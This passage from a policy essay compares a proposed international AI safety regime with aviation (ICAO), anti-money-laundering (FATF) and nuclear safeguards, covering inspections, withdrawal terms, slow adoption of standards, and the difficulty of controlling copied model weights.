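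These audits should give more weight to results than to laws, so a country with an excellent AI statute but no inspectors should fail. Both ICAO and the FATF found that governments improve their laws faster than their enforcement.

The FATF's market pressure would be harder to reproduce for AI, because customers of a careless AI developer have less to fear than an airline's passengers or a bank that handles dirty money. Governments could create similar pressure by fining cloud companies that rent large amounts of computing power to developers in listed countries without extra checks. That might persuade a country that relies on foreign data centres to comply, but it would have little effect on China, which has its own cloud companies.

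An AI agreement would need two provisions from the start, both based on lessons from nuclear safeguards. Inspectors need the right to look for undeclared data centres and to use intelligence from member governments, because a country that cheats will not declare the sites that would expose it. The agreement also needs terms for leaving, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. A country that bought advanced chips as a member could be required to return them, or keep them under inspection, if it left. It might refuse, as North Korea probably would have, but the other members would at least have already agreed on what counted as a breach.

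None of the three regimes is a good model for putting new rules into effect quickly. The FATF extended its rules to cryptocurrency firms in 2018 and 2019, fairly soon after the market began to grow rapidly, but in 2025 it found that only about 30% of the countries it had assessed largely met that standard. ICAO reports that a third of its members still struggle to update their aviation laws and regulations on time. An AI body could approve a new test in a month and then wait years for members to change their national laws, unless they had agreed beforehand that technical updates would apply automatically.

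### Software can be copied

A sceptic can object that all these comparisons mislead, because a model's weights, unlike an airliner or a kilogram of plutonium, can be in thousands of places at once. An inspector who finds missing plutonium can hope to get it back, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have already downloaded.

The nuclear case is a partial reply, because designs for centrifuges and bombs are also information. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received plans for a weapon, but it was still far from having one when it gave up its programme in 2003. It lacked the nuclear material and the factories to produce it, and safeguards worked by controlling these scarce inputs.

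For AI, the scarce part is training, which can take tens of thousands of chips, and inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a site that large. The finished model needs far fewer chips to run, and a 400-gigabyte model could fit on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Anyone who steals the model gets the equivalent of a nuclear bomb's design and most of its material in one file.

Money is a closer comparison to AI models than plutonium is, because money and models can both cross borders electronically in seconds. The FATF puts duties on the banks that criminals need in order to spend their money openly, rather than trying to follow every payment. Cloud companies could play a similar role when people rent computers to run dangerous models, but someone who owns a suitable server can avoid them.

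The objection is therefore right about models that have already escaped, and nothing like nuclear accounting would work for copies of weights. It is much weaker against inspecting training runs, security and regulators before a model escapes. An AI regime can also tolerate less failure than an aviation regime. Aviation authorities can ground a faulty aircraft after the first crash and protect passengers on later flights, but inspection can prevent the spread of a dangerous open-weight model only before its release.
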